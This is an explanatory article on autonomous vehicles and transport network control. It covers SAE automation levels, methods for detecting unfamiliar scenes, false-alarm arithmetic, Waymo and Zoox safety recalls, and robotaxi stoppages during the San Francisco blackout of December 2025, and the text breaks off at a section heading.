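# Autonomous vehicles and real-time control of transport networks: reliability, unforeseen changes and oversight

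## What does software decide in real time in a transport network?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that software drives, with no person steering or braking. Engineers use the term "automated driving system" for the hardware and software that do all the driving. The best-known autonomous vehicles are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers through city streets with nobody in the driver's seat. Older kinds of automatic control on the roads change traffic signals with the flow of cars, lower motorway speed limits as a queue builds, and direct drivers around jams through navigation apps. Railways use similar software to decide which train goes first through a junction, and air traffic services use it to hold flights back from crowded airspace.

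All of this software works in real time, meaning that a correct answer is of little use if it comes late. The acceptable delay depends on the decision. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so braking half a second late adds about 7 metres to its stopping distance. A traffic signal can usually wait a few seconds for its next instruction, and a plan for the afternoon's flights can take many minutes to compute.

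### Vehicle, fleet and network

The decisions fall into three layers. At the vehicle layer, software steers, brakes and accelerates a single vehicle, choosing each action within fractions of a second. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a widely cited vocabulary from a standards body for vehicle engineers, divides driving into operational, tactical and strategic effort. Operational effort means making split-second corrections to steering and speed. Tactical effort means choosing manoeuvres and their timing, such as when to change lanes or overtake. Strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. An automated driving system does the operational and tactical work, while strategic work is outside its task by definition.

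In a robotaxi service, the fleet layer makes strategic decisions over seconds to minutes. Dispatch software matches cars with riders, picks routes, and sends idle cars to charge or to wait where it predicts demand. Much of this work involves empty cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. People also work at this layer as remote assistants, giving guidance when a car's software cannot determine how to proceed.

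The network layer governs shared roads, tracks and airspace. A network controller is software that uses live data to set signals, routes, speeds or priorities for many vehicles at once. A signal controller may extend a green light by a few seconds. A rail controller may let an express overtake a late freight train, with effects that last an hour. Air traffic flow managers may hold an aircraft at its gate because a storm will halve the landing rate at its destination three hours later.

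The layers differ in authority as well as speed. A robotaxi company can send instructions directly to its own cars. A city can change a traffic light but cannot control the vehicles directly, so its plan works only if drivers and automated driving systems respond to the light as expected. Often neither the company nor the city knows the other's immediate plans for sending cars or timing signals.

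### The control loop

Software at every layer repeats the same five steps: sensing, estimating, predicting, choosing and acting. It then senses again to measure the effect of its action.

A robotaxi has cameras and usually radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A traffic signal often has only coils of wire in the road surface, which detect the metal of a car above them. No sensor measures the whole situation, so the software has to estimate it from the raw readings. It might classify a cluster of laser points as a probable cyclist, or estimate that six cars have crossed a coil since the light turned red. It then predicts what will happen over the next few seconds for the cyclist, or the next few minutes for the queue of cars. Finally, it compares the available actions against its goals and limits, chooses one, and sends a command to the brakes, the light or the dispatch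 system.

Because the loop repeats, it can correct small errors. If the car brakes slightly too little, the next reading shows the gap closing and the next command corrects it. Repetition gives less protection against a wrong estimate that persists, because every later step relies on that estimate, even if the step itself works properly.

The loops also affect one another. When a network controller turns a light red, approaching cars stop, and the coils detect them and send readings back to the same controller. When a dispatch system sends fifty cars to a stadium before a match ends, the signals nearby detect the extra traffic but receive no data on its cause. This is normally manageable because the loops run at different speeds. A car can treat the signal timings as fixed for the few seconds that matter to it, and the signal controller can treat individual cars as a steady flow. A sudden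 closure disrupts this separation because all the layers have to change their plans within the same few minutes.

### Levels and limits of automated driving

SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5 according to how the driver and the system divide the driving tasks. In the table, "fallback" means the response when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle.

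| Level | SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding to the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
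| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Any road a driver could manage |

Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. Level 2 is already common in private cars, but the driver still has to watch the road the whole time. Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* cites a Chinese official who said that 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles in China had Level 2 systems by July 2026. Robotaxis without a driver are Level 4. A system's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, not on how it performs in a test, so a car can drive badly and still be Level 4.

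The word "limited" in the last column refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions the manufacturer designed the system to work in. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. A robotaxi's domain is far larger, perhaps most of a city in most weather, and much harder to write down completely.

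When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 4 the system must be able to do this without human help, which may mean stopping in the current lane, stopping on the shoulder or driving back to the depot. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous. One difficulty is that the definition covers the risk of a crash but not the effect of a stopped car on the traffic behind it.

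Remote assistance means that a distant person gives the vehicle information or advice while the vehicle goes on driving itself. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and confirms that the car may drive over it. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person steers and brakes. The difference matters for timing, since advice about a bag can arrive ten seconds late and a braking command cannot. (The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and lists it for revision, so some of this wording may change.)

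A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the examples a system learned from and the conditions it meets in use. The term comes from machine learning and is not part of the SAE vocabulary. Much of the software in a modern robotaxi learned its behaviour from examples. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, Baidu trains the cars of Apollo Go, the largest robotaxi service in China, partly on simulated roads, and Tesla trains its software on video of people driving. A distribution shift can occur without the car leaving its operational design domain, although the two are easily confused. A street inside the permitted area may contain something the examples never did, even on a dry day and at a legal speed. A car can also leave the domain without a distribution shift, since a street just outside the permitted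 area may look exactly like the training data.

### A burst water main

Suppose a water main bursts under a city street at 8:10 on a weekday morning. Water floods both lanes, and no map shows a closure yet.

A robotaxi turns into the street a minute later. Its cameras detect a moving brown surface where the map shows asphalt, and its lidar may get few clean reflections from the water. The software estimates that something covers the road but cannot establish how deep it is or whether the surface beneath still holds. It predicts that the van ahead will brake, and it slows the car to a stop. The vehicle layer does all this within a second or two. It is less clear whether the car has left its operational design domain. Under the SAE text, the automated driving system makes that judgement, because rain or hidden lane markings can come and go during a trip without ending it.

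The car then sends a request for remote assistance. SAE International gives a similar example, in which a car meets unannounced roadworks, reports that it cannot get round them, and receives a new path from a person, which it then drives by itself. Here the remote assistant sees the water on the camera feed and sends the car back the way it came. This solves the problem for one car, but the dispatch software still has to mark the street as closed, reroute every other car due to use it, and move the pick-up points of riders waiting there. Otherwise, the next thirty cars will each reach the water and send the assistants another request.

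Once the closure is recorded, the thirty cars take a parallel avenue. Navigation apps detect slow traffic and send human drivers there too. The coils under the avenue register a growing queue, and an adaptive signal controller gives the avenue more green time and the side streets less. If the water reaches a railway underpass, the rail controller lowers the speed limit there and changes the order of trains for the rest of the morning. Some passengers from the late trains call robotaxis, so decisions in the network layer create new demand in the fleet layer.

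But if the first robotaxi stopped on top of a detector coil, the signal controller may count it as waiting traffic and give a green light to a street that nobody can use, even though every component is working as its makers intended.

### Reliability, safety and availability

A system is reliable if it works as specified, safe if it does not cause harm, and available if it keeps serving the people who depend on it. Engineers often calculate availability by dividing the mean time between stoppages by the sum of that time and the mean time to restore service.

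A robotaxi designed to stop whenever its software cannot interpret the scene may stop in the middle of a junction. The car is reliable, since it followed its specification, and it is unlikely to hit anyone while it stands still. But it is no longer available to its passenger, and it makes the junction less available to everyone else. It may also put people at risk by blocking an ambulance. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which relays an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that an ambulance was stuck behind a robotaxi for 40 minutes during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. A car designed to creep forward instead would clear the junction sooner, but with a higher chance of a collision there.

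A fleet can have high average availability and still obstruct traffic often. The same article cites Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, who says such a delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve. Suppose each car makes one unnecessary stop of that length in every 1,000 hours of driving. Its availability is then 1,000 ÷ 1,000.33, or about 99.97 percent. But 4,000 such cars on the road together would make four stops an hour, and on average more than one would be obstructing traffic at any moment. Clustered stops would disrupt a city much more than the same number spread over a week.

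### The scale in late 2026

In late 2026, Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to GSMinfo. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Компанія Waymo відкрила підліткам доступ до роботаксі у шести містах США*, which cites TechCrunch. Most of these rides are in California, where regulators' data cited by Hubbard show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026 alone. The company reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). California ordered Waymo off freeways in November 2026, and the company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

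Chinese operators work at a similar scale, though they publish different measures. Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*. Figures in City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It* (2026) imply that it provided about 350,000 rides a week early in the year. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed for 3,500 by December, according to am730's *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*. Goldman Sachs estimated the world's commercial fleet at roughly 7,000 vehicles in 2025, according to Global Times. Waymo and Pony.ai together now have nearly that many.

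Adaptive signals are older, and good recent counts are scarce. The US Federal Highway Administration put them at less than 1 percent of the country's traffic signals on a web page that was online in 2018, so the figure is a weak guide to 2026. Agencies tend to install them by corridor or district. One scheme in the New Jersey Meadowlands was meant to cover more than 128 signals and had just over 50 working by June 2013. Even a scheme of that size affects every vehicle that passes through, whether a person or software is driving.

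## How does a driverless car handle a situation it was not prepared for?

No manufacturer can collect examples of everything a car will meet on the road, so an automated driving system needs a way to deal with scenes unlike those in its training data. The robotaxi at the burst water main did this well. It detected the water, assigned low confidence to its own reading, stopped and requested help. Robotaxis on real roads have failed at each of those steps, and US recall filings from 2025 and 2026 describe many of the failures in detail.

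### From noticing to stopping

A driverless car can most easily notice a change by comparing the road with its map. Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps prepared in advance, so a barrier across a mapped lane appears as a mismatch between the map and the live sensor data. The mismatch shows that something has changed, but not how the car should respond. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) lists displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' signals among the things at roadworks that software has to interpret from context. Some changes barely produce a mismatch. For example, a lane closed by a few cones has the same asphalt and painted lines as the day before.

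The software also has to estimate how uncertain it is. A neural network that classifies objects produces a score for each class it was trained to recognise, and the scores usually add up to 1. Training makes these scores accurate as probabilities only for objects like those in the training set. A network trained on five classes will divide its score among those five even when shown a sixth kind of object, and it may give 0.99 to one of them. Engineers therefore want a separate measure of uncertainty, which can come from two sources. One is ambiguous input, such as a distant shape in fog, which remains ambiguous however many examples the network has learned from. The other is a gap in the training data, which might not include an overturned lorry seen from below, even though the lorry may be clearly visible.

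How the car responds depends on how long it can wait. It can slow down and continue if the next few sensor readings may settle the doubt, or reroute if the software has identified an obstacle it cannot pass. It can ask for help when a person could resolve the doubt from the camera feed. According to a Waymo blog post quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the company's cars are designed to treat traffic signals that have lost power as four-way stops, but may occasionally request a confirmation check from a person. Stopping is the last resort and carries its own risks.

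A car has fewer of these options at higher speeds. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* points out that braking is often enough to get a car out of a confusing situation at 15 to 40 km/h, but at about 100 km/h the stopping distance is much longer and a remote operator's answer takes time to arrive. At that speed, a car travels almost 280 metres while waiting ten seconds for an answer.

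### Detecting unfamiliar input

One common way to detect an unfamiliar scene is to compare the outputs of several models. Engineers might train five networks on the same data from different random starting values, then run all five on each scene. The networks tend to give similar answers on familiar scenes because they were trained on similar examples. On an unfamiliar scene, their answers can differ widely. Suppose the five networks estimate the probability that a brown surface is safe to drive on as 0.95, 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.80. The average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.31. If all five had given 0.55, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero, which suggests a familiar kind of ambiguity. Because the networks share their training data, however, they can all give the same wrong answer. Running five networks also takes roughly five times as much computing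 as running one, and the car has only a fraction of a second to respond.

A second method measures distance from the training data. Inside a network, each scene becomes a long list of numbers, or vector, and similar scenes usually produce similar vectors. Engineers record the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the vectors from the training set. For a new scene with vector x, they can then calculate the Mahalanobis distance:

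D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

When the input is a single value instead of a vector, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a reading of 18 has a distance of 4. The software raises an alarm when the distance passes a threshold. But the distance measures how unusual the network's representation of a scene is, which is a poor guide to danger. A person in a parade costume may be far from the training data and need only ordinary care, while a dangerous flooded lane may be close to it because it looks like wet asphalt.

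Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the threshold, and it works with either of the scores above. Engineers set aside n familiar scenes that played no part in training and calculate a score for each. For a new scene, they count how many of the n scores are at least as high as the new one. If that count is k, the new scene gets the value

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

and the software raises an alarm when p is no larger than a chosen limit α. As long as the new scene comes from the same source as the stored ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most α, whatever network produced the scores. In its more usual form the method gives a set of possible labels, such as "puddle or deep water", and the planning software can then act on the more dangerous of the two.

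The guarantee limits how often the detector raises false alarms, but not how often it misses unfamiliar scenes, which depends on the underlying score. With n stored scenes, the smallest possible value of p is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm limit of one in a million needs about a million stored scenes. The calculation also assumes that the stored and new scenes are interchangeable. Camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart violate this assumption, as do scenes from a city where the company has never driven.

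Researchers often judge a detector of unfamiliar images by its false-alarm rate when it is set to catch 95 percent of them. These tests typically include far more unfamiliar images than a car would meet, so a good result may not show how the detector would behave on the road. Waymo's recall filings on school buses, floods and work zones contain no detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot compare its cars with any published test.

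### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95 percent of novel scenes while raising a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary ones. A million scenes then contain 100 novel ones, of which the detector catches 95. The other 999,900 scenes produce 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1 in 106.

If the car assesses one scene a second, the detector raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds, or 36 times an hour. If a remote assistant spent 30 seconds on each alarm, every hour of driving would take up 18 minutes of a person's time. A fleet of 4,000 cars would need 1,200 assistants working at any moment, nearly all of them looking at ordinary streets. If the car instead stopped for each alarm, it would be useless as a taxi.

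Designers can reduce the number of alarms by raising the threshold, but the system then misses more of the scenes it is meant to detect. The table shows the results for a million scenes. The detection rates in the second and third rows are assumptions chosen to illustrate this trade-off.

| False-alarm rate | Novel scenes caught | Novel scenes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
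|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 60 | 40 | about 100 | 38% |

The strictest setting misses eight times as many novel scenes as the first, although it looks best to a passenger or a remote assistant. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. At the first setting, stopping for every alarm is worthwhile only if driving on through a novel scene is, on average, more than about 105 times as harmful as a needless stop.

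Needless stops cause harm. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes a TechCrunch investigation of US workplace-safety data, which linked dozens of injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in one year to sudden stops and other driving errors. The most common cause was abrupt braking, often for debris that did not exist. The article also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that automated cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the roadside.

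The software can reduce the problem by matching its response to the strength of the alarm. It can ease off the accelerator on a weak alarm, since slowing slightly does little harm, and stop fully only on a strong one. It can also wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but successive camera frames share the same errors, and the car keeps moving while it waits.

A better option is to use reports from other cars. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an average over all roads, and it is far too low for a ramp where another car has just reported a closure. If half the scenes at that ramp are novel, the same detector's alarms will be right about 99 times in 100, so it may be worth stopping there for an alarm that a car could ignore on an average street.

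### Hazards the software missed

A driverless car can fail to detect a hazard, or it can detect the hazard and then draw the wrong conclusion or choose the wrong action. A better detector helps only with the first kind of failure. Recalls have involved both kinds. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy that the manufacturer files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Robotaxi recalls seldom require a workshop visit, because the company can usually update the cars' software remotely.

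The closed ramps in Phoenix are a clear case of software failing to recognise a road closure, even though the construction was planned in advance. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to NHTSA, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve the cars' recognition of closures.

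On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said in a filing that the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger on a May trip, said his car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights. His account doesn't establish which cause applied, since a car could have accelerated either after missing the closure or while steering away from something else.

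Waymo decided in June to recall 3,871 cars for a software update. The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and reduced speed when a car detected that it might be in one. The company also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car inside a zone. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The problem returned in the autumn. Infobae reports 11 cases of Waymo cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November.

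Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University whom Clubic cites, links such errors to Waymo's move towards "end-to-end" software, which learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. In his view, subtle details such as a gap between two cones can confuse this software because a familiar object appears in an unusual context. If he is right, a detector for unfamiliar objects would not help much, because cones, asphalt and gaps are all common in the training data and only their arrangement shows that the lane is closed.

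Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) describes how, on 20 June 2026, an empty car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Engadget's survey adds that the car drove into the emergency. Zoox stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. It recalled all 105 of its cars in July and addressed the fault through software. Engadget mentions no second smoke incident, but a rare failure has few chances to recur in such a small fleet.

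### Hazards the software detected and misread

A driverless car can detect everything it needs to and still do the wrong thing, as Waymo's cars did around school buses. US drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars slowed or stopped for the bus as they should, but then drove on because the software determined that they might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.

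The trouble began with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. The new predictions triggered an existing feature, meant to keep cars from obstructing buses, in the wrong place. Police issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no car hit anyone. But in one of the 19 cases that the Austin school district recorded, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

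Waymo sent out a software correction between 5 and 17 November 2025 to stop its cars from moving off to make way for another vehicle when they should be waiting for a school bus. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers. The school district counted five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The rollout was gradual, so some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction, but that cannot explain the later violations. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed, and most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

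On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and continued. The flood then swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. A lower threshold for detecting water would not have saved the car, because it had already detected the flood. It should have stopped instead of continuing cautiously.

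While it worked on a final remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where they were more likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. Some weeks later, a Waymo car nevertheless drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused service there.

On 18 November, Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped in floodwater and blocked traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one that stood in a flooded crosswalk while drivers steered round it, and another that sat in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. Waymo paused service across the city until the weather improved. Stopping was probably safer than driving into deep water, but the cars stopped only after reaching the flood. If they had assessed the water earlier, they could have turned onto another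 street.

At a junction under manual control, a driverless car can fail by not retaining an earlier signal. Waymo reported that on 8 May 2026 one of its cars stopped at the line when a police officer signalled it to, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably covers the same event. It records a collision at a police-directed junction in Austin that month, at 8 mph and with no reported injuries.

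The software needed to keep following the officer's instruction after the officer disappeared from view. Zoox had to correct a related fault a year earlier, when it disclosed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a car moving off from a stop might lose track of a person lying beside it. Waymo began sending out its correction for directed junctions in mid-September 2026, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. That is too recent to tell whether the problem will return.

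### The November incidents on US 101 and Interstate 280

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November 2026. Press accounts give no technical cause, so it is unclear whether the software missed the closure or misjudged it. The cars were running the software that Waymo had updated in June to deal with construction zones.

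The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. No sign announces it, and Hogan recalls being confused by his first one, but he slowed down because the officer clearly did not want to be overtaken. TecnoAndroid reports that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the hard shoulder until officers blocked that too. The car seems to have detected the police vehicles well enough to steer round them, so the more likely error is that its software treated an order to stay back as slow traffic.

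Also on 6 November, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain so that its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three more cars drove into coned-off areas on 9 November. California's freeway ban followed two days later. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for directed junctions, each covering about 4,500 cars. Waymo did not yet have a final software remedy for the closed-lane problem when it announced that recall.

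### Recurrence after a fix

Waymo replies that these events are rare and have done little harm. Potter quotes the company as calling them "largely isolated incidents", and a spokesperson described the November recalls to Engadget as standard steps in refining the technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo also claims far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Its claim of little harm is mostly fair. The company reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn freeway closures, and the flood in San Antonio destroyed only property. But the car at the directed junction did crash, and workers and police getting out of the way may have helped prevent collisions in work zones.

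It is harder to call the incidents "isolated". All 13 Phoenix and Bay Area incidents listed in the June recall happened on three days, and seven cars made the same kind of error on 18 May alone. Cars with the same software tend to respond to the same closure in the same way, so one confusing set of cones can mislead every car that reaches it. Such errors may be rare per mile but still likely when a car meets the kind of closure that confuses it. Reuters also reports that the top US road-safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders.

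The autumn entries into freeway work zones show that Waymo's June update did not solve the problem, but the update may have made such entries less likely. Waymo's filings list 13 entries over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn, but the number of closures its cars passed correctly is missing for both periods. The fleet had grown by autumn, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so the rate of entries per closure could have fallen. Data are also missing for an earlier recall over collisions with gates and chains. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo stated that new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but did not say by how much.

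The most likely explanation is that many fixes were too narrow. Engineers can correct how a car responds to the ramp sign or arrangement of cones in an incident report and test the correction on similar examples, but the next closure will look different. School buses, roadworks and heavy rain are also ordinary parts of driving, so calling each failure an edge case understates how often the cars will face similar conditions.

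Limits on where the cars may drive can make up for some of this, provided the software can detect when a car has reached the limit. A ban on all freeways is easy to enforce with a map. Waymo's narrower limits of 6 November depended on knowing which freeways would have closed lanes, and three cars encountered closures within three days.

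## Why can a whole robotaxi fleet stop at once?

The cars in a robotaxi fleet share software, which can lead many of them into the same error. They also share maps, cloud services, a pool of remote assistants and often a mobile network. A fault in any of these can affect hundreds of cars. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that designers expected to fail separately. Human taxi drivers may share a dispatch app, but each can decide alone how to cross a junction when the traffic lights go out.

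### What the cars share

How a stoppage develops gives some indication of its cause. After a faulty software release, cars would tend to stop one by one as each met the situation that triggers the fault. A mapping error would stop them all at the same spot. If the cars needed a cloud service to keep driving and it failed, they could stop all over the city within minutes. The loss of a mobile network would affect one area, and people's phones there would lose service too. If there are too few remote assistants, the stoppage builds up more slowly. Waits lengthen as requests accumulate, and each car moves off once it gets an answer.

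A car that stores its maps and runs all its driving software on board may keep driving for some time without a connection, while one that relies on the connection may stop as soon as it drops. A single event can also disable several services the fleet shares. A power cut turns off traffic signals, may shut down mobile masts once their batteries run out, and can close the depots where the cars charge.

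### One stopped car and a hundred

When one robotaxi stops at a junction, other drivers can usually steer round it, and a crew can soon reach it. If a hundred stop in the same hour, they may also block the detours, the crews' routes and one another.

If stopped cars block 1 in every 100 junctions and an ambulance has to cross 20, the chance that it meets at least one blockage is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, assuming the blockages are independent. If the cars block 1 junction in 10, the chance rises to 88 percent. The ambulance can easily go round one blocked junction, but that is harder when the neighbouring streets are jammed too. An engineer who assesses each stop separately will miss this, because they will assign the hundredth stop the same small risk as the first.

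The definition of a minimal risk condition does little to prevent the problem because it allows a car to stop in a live traffic lane. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He says a car arguably belongs at Level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback, rather than Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote assistance in a way a human driver would not.

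### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of Pacific Gas and Electric, the local power company, cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi passenger services, that the first traffic signals went dark at noon. When a Waymo car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can safely cross a dark signal, it waits for the answer. Waymo reported no notable problems with this during the first hours.

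SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, reports that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get in. At about 3 pm, Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power, but it kept carrying passengers. An hour later, the company told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city, according to the newspaper's account in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

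At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The ambulance that lost 40 minutes behind a robotaxi set out at 5:14 pm. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and 5:55 to ask when a crew would arrive. Meanwhile, a fire had broken out near Grant Avenue, and the city messaged robotaxi companies at 5:32 and 5:37 to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue and held up one of the fire units. The dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. By then Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire engine.

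Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, almost six hours after the first signals went dark. The cars still had to leave the streets, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm. At 8:24 pm, Mawakana texted the mayor that the locations he had listed were clear and that every car had pulled over or was heading back to base. Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

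### What the published numbers count

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first treated the number of stoppages as confidential. Waymo then disclosed it in the January filing. Fast Company's later investigation, which GSMinfo relays, took its figure of nearly 1,600 stops from that filing. Other published figures differ because they measure different things.

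| Figure | What it counts | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed on the Saturday | Includes no waiting times |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more, in the outage area between noon and 11 pm, in which a car could not proceed without outside help | Includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion |
| 829 | Waymo cars that spent any time in that area during those hours | Does not show how many were there at once |
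| 63 | Cars that people had to retrieve by hand | May include cars parked out of the way |
| 42 | Separate incidents involving driverless cars that the city identified from reports between 2 pm and midnight | Misses incidents that nobody reported |

The figure of 7,000 crossings comes from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the blackout. Dividing the 1,593 stops by this figure would not give a failure rate, because some stops were unrelated to dark signals and a car could cross a signal after a long wait. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this confuses stops with cars. The 829 cars in the area averaged almost two stops each.

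CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* describes the 63 cases as cars stopped in intersections. SFCTA describes them as manual retrievals, which is more likely to be right because it matches the filing. Waymo stated that the car drove on by itself after over 96 percent of the 1,593 stops, which leaves at most 63 where it did not.

The city recorded 42 incidents, compared with six the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers 42 an undercount because its staff prioritized running the transport system over filling in reports.

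The most useful figure would be how long Waymo's cars obstructed traffic, but the company declined to give it to the city's supervisors. In the count of 1,593 stops, a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one. The stops would total about 80 hours if they averaged three minutes each, and about 265 hours if they averaged ten.

### Three explanations

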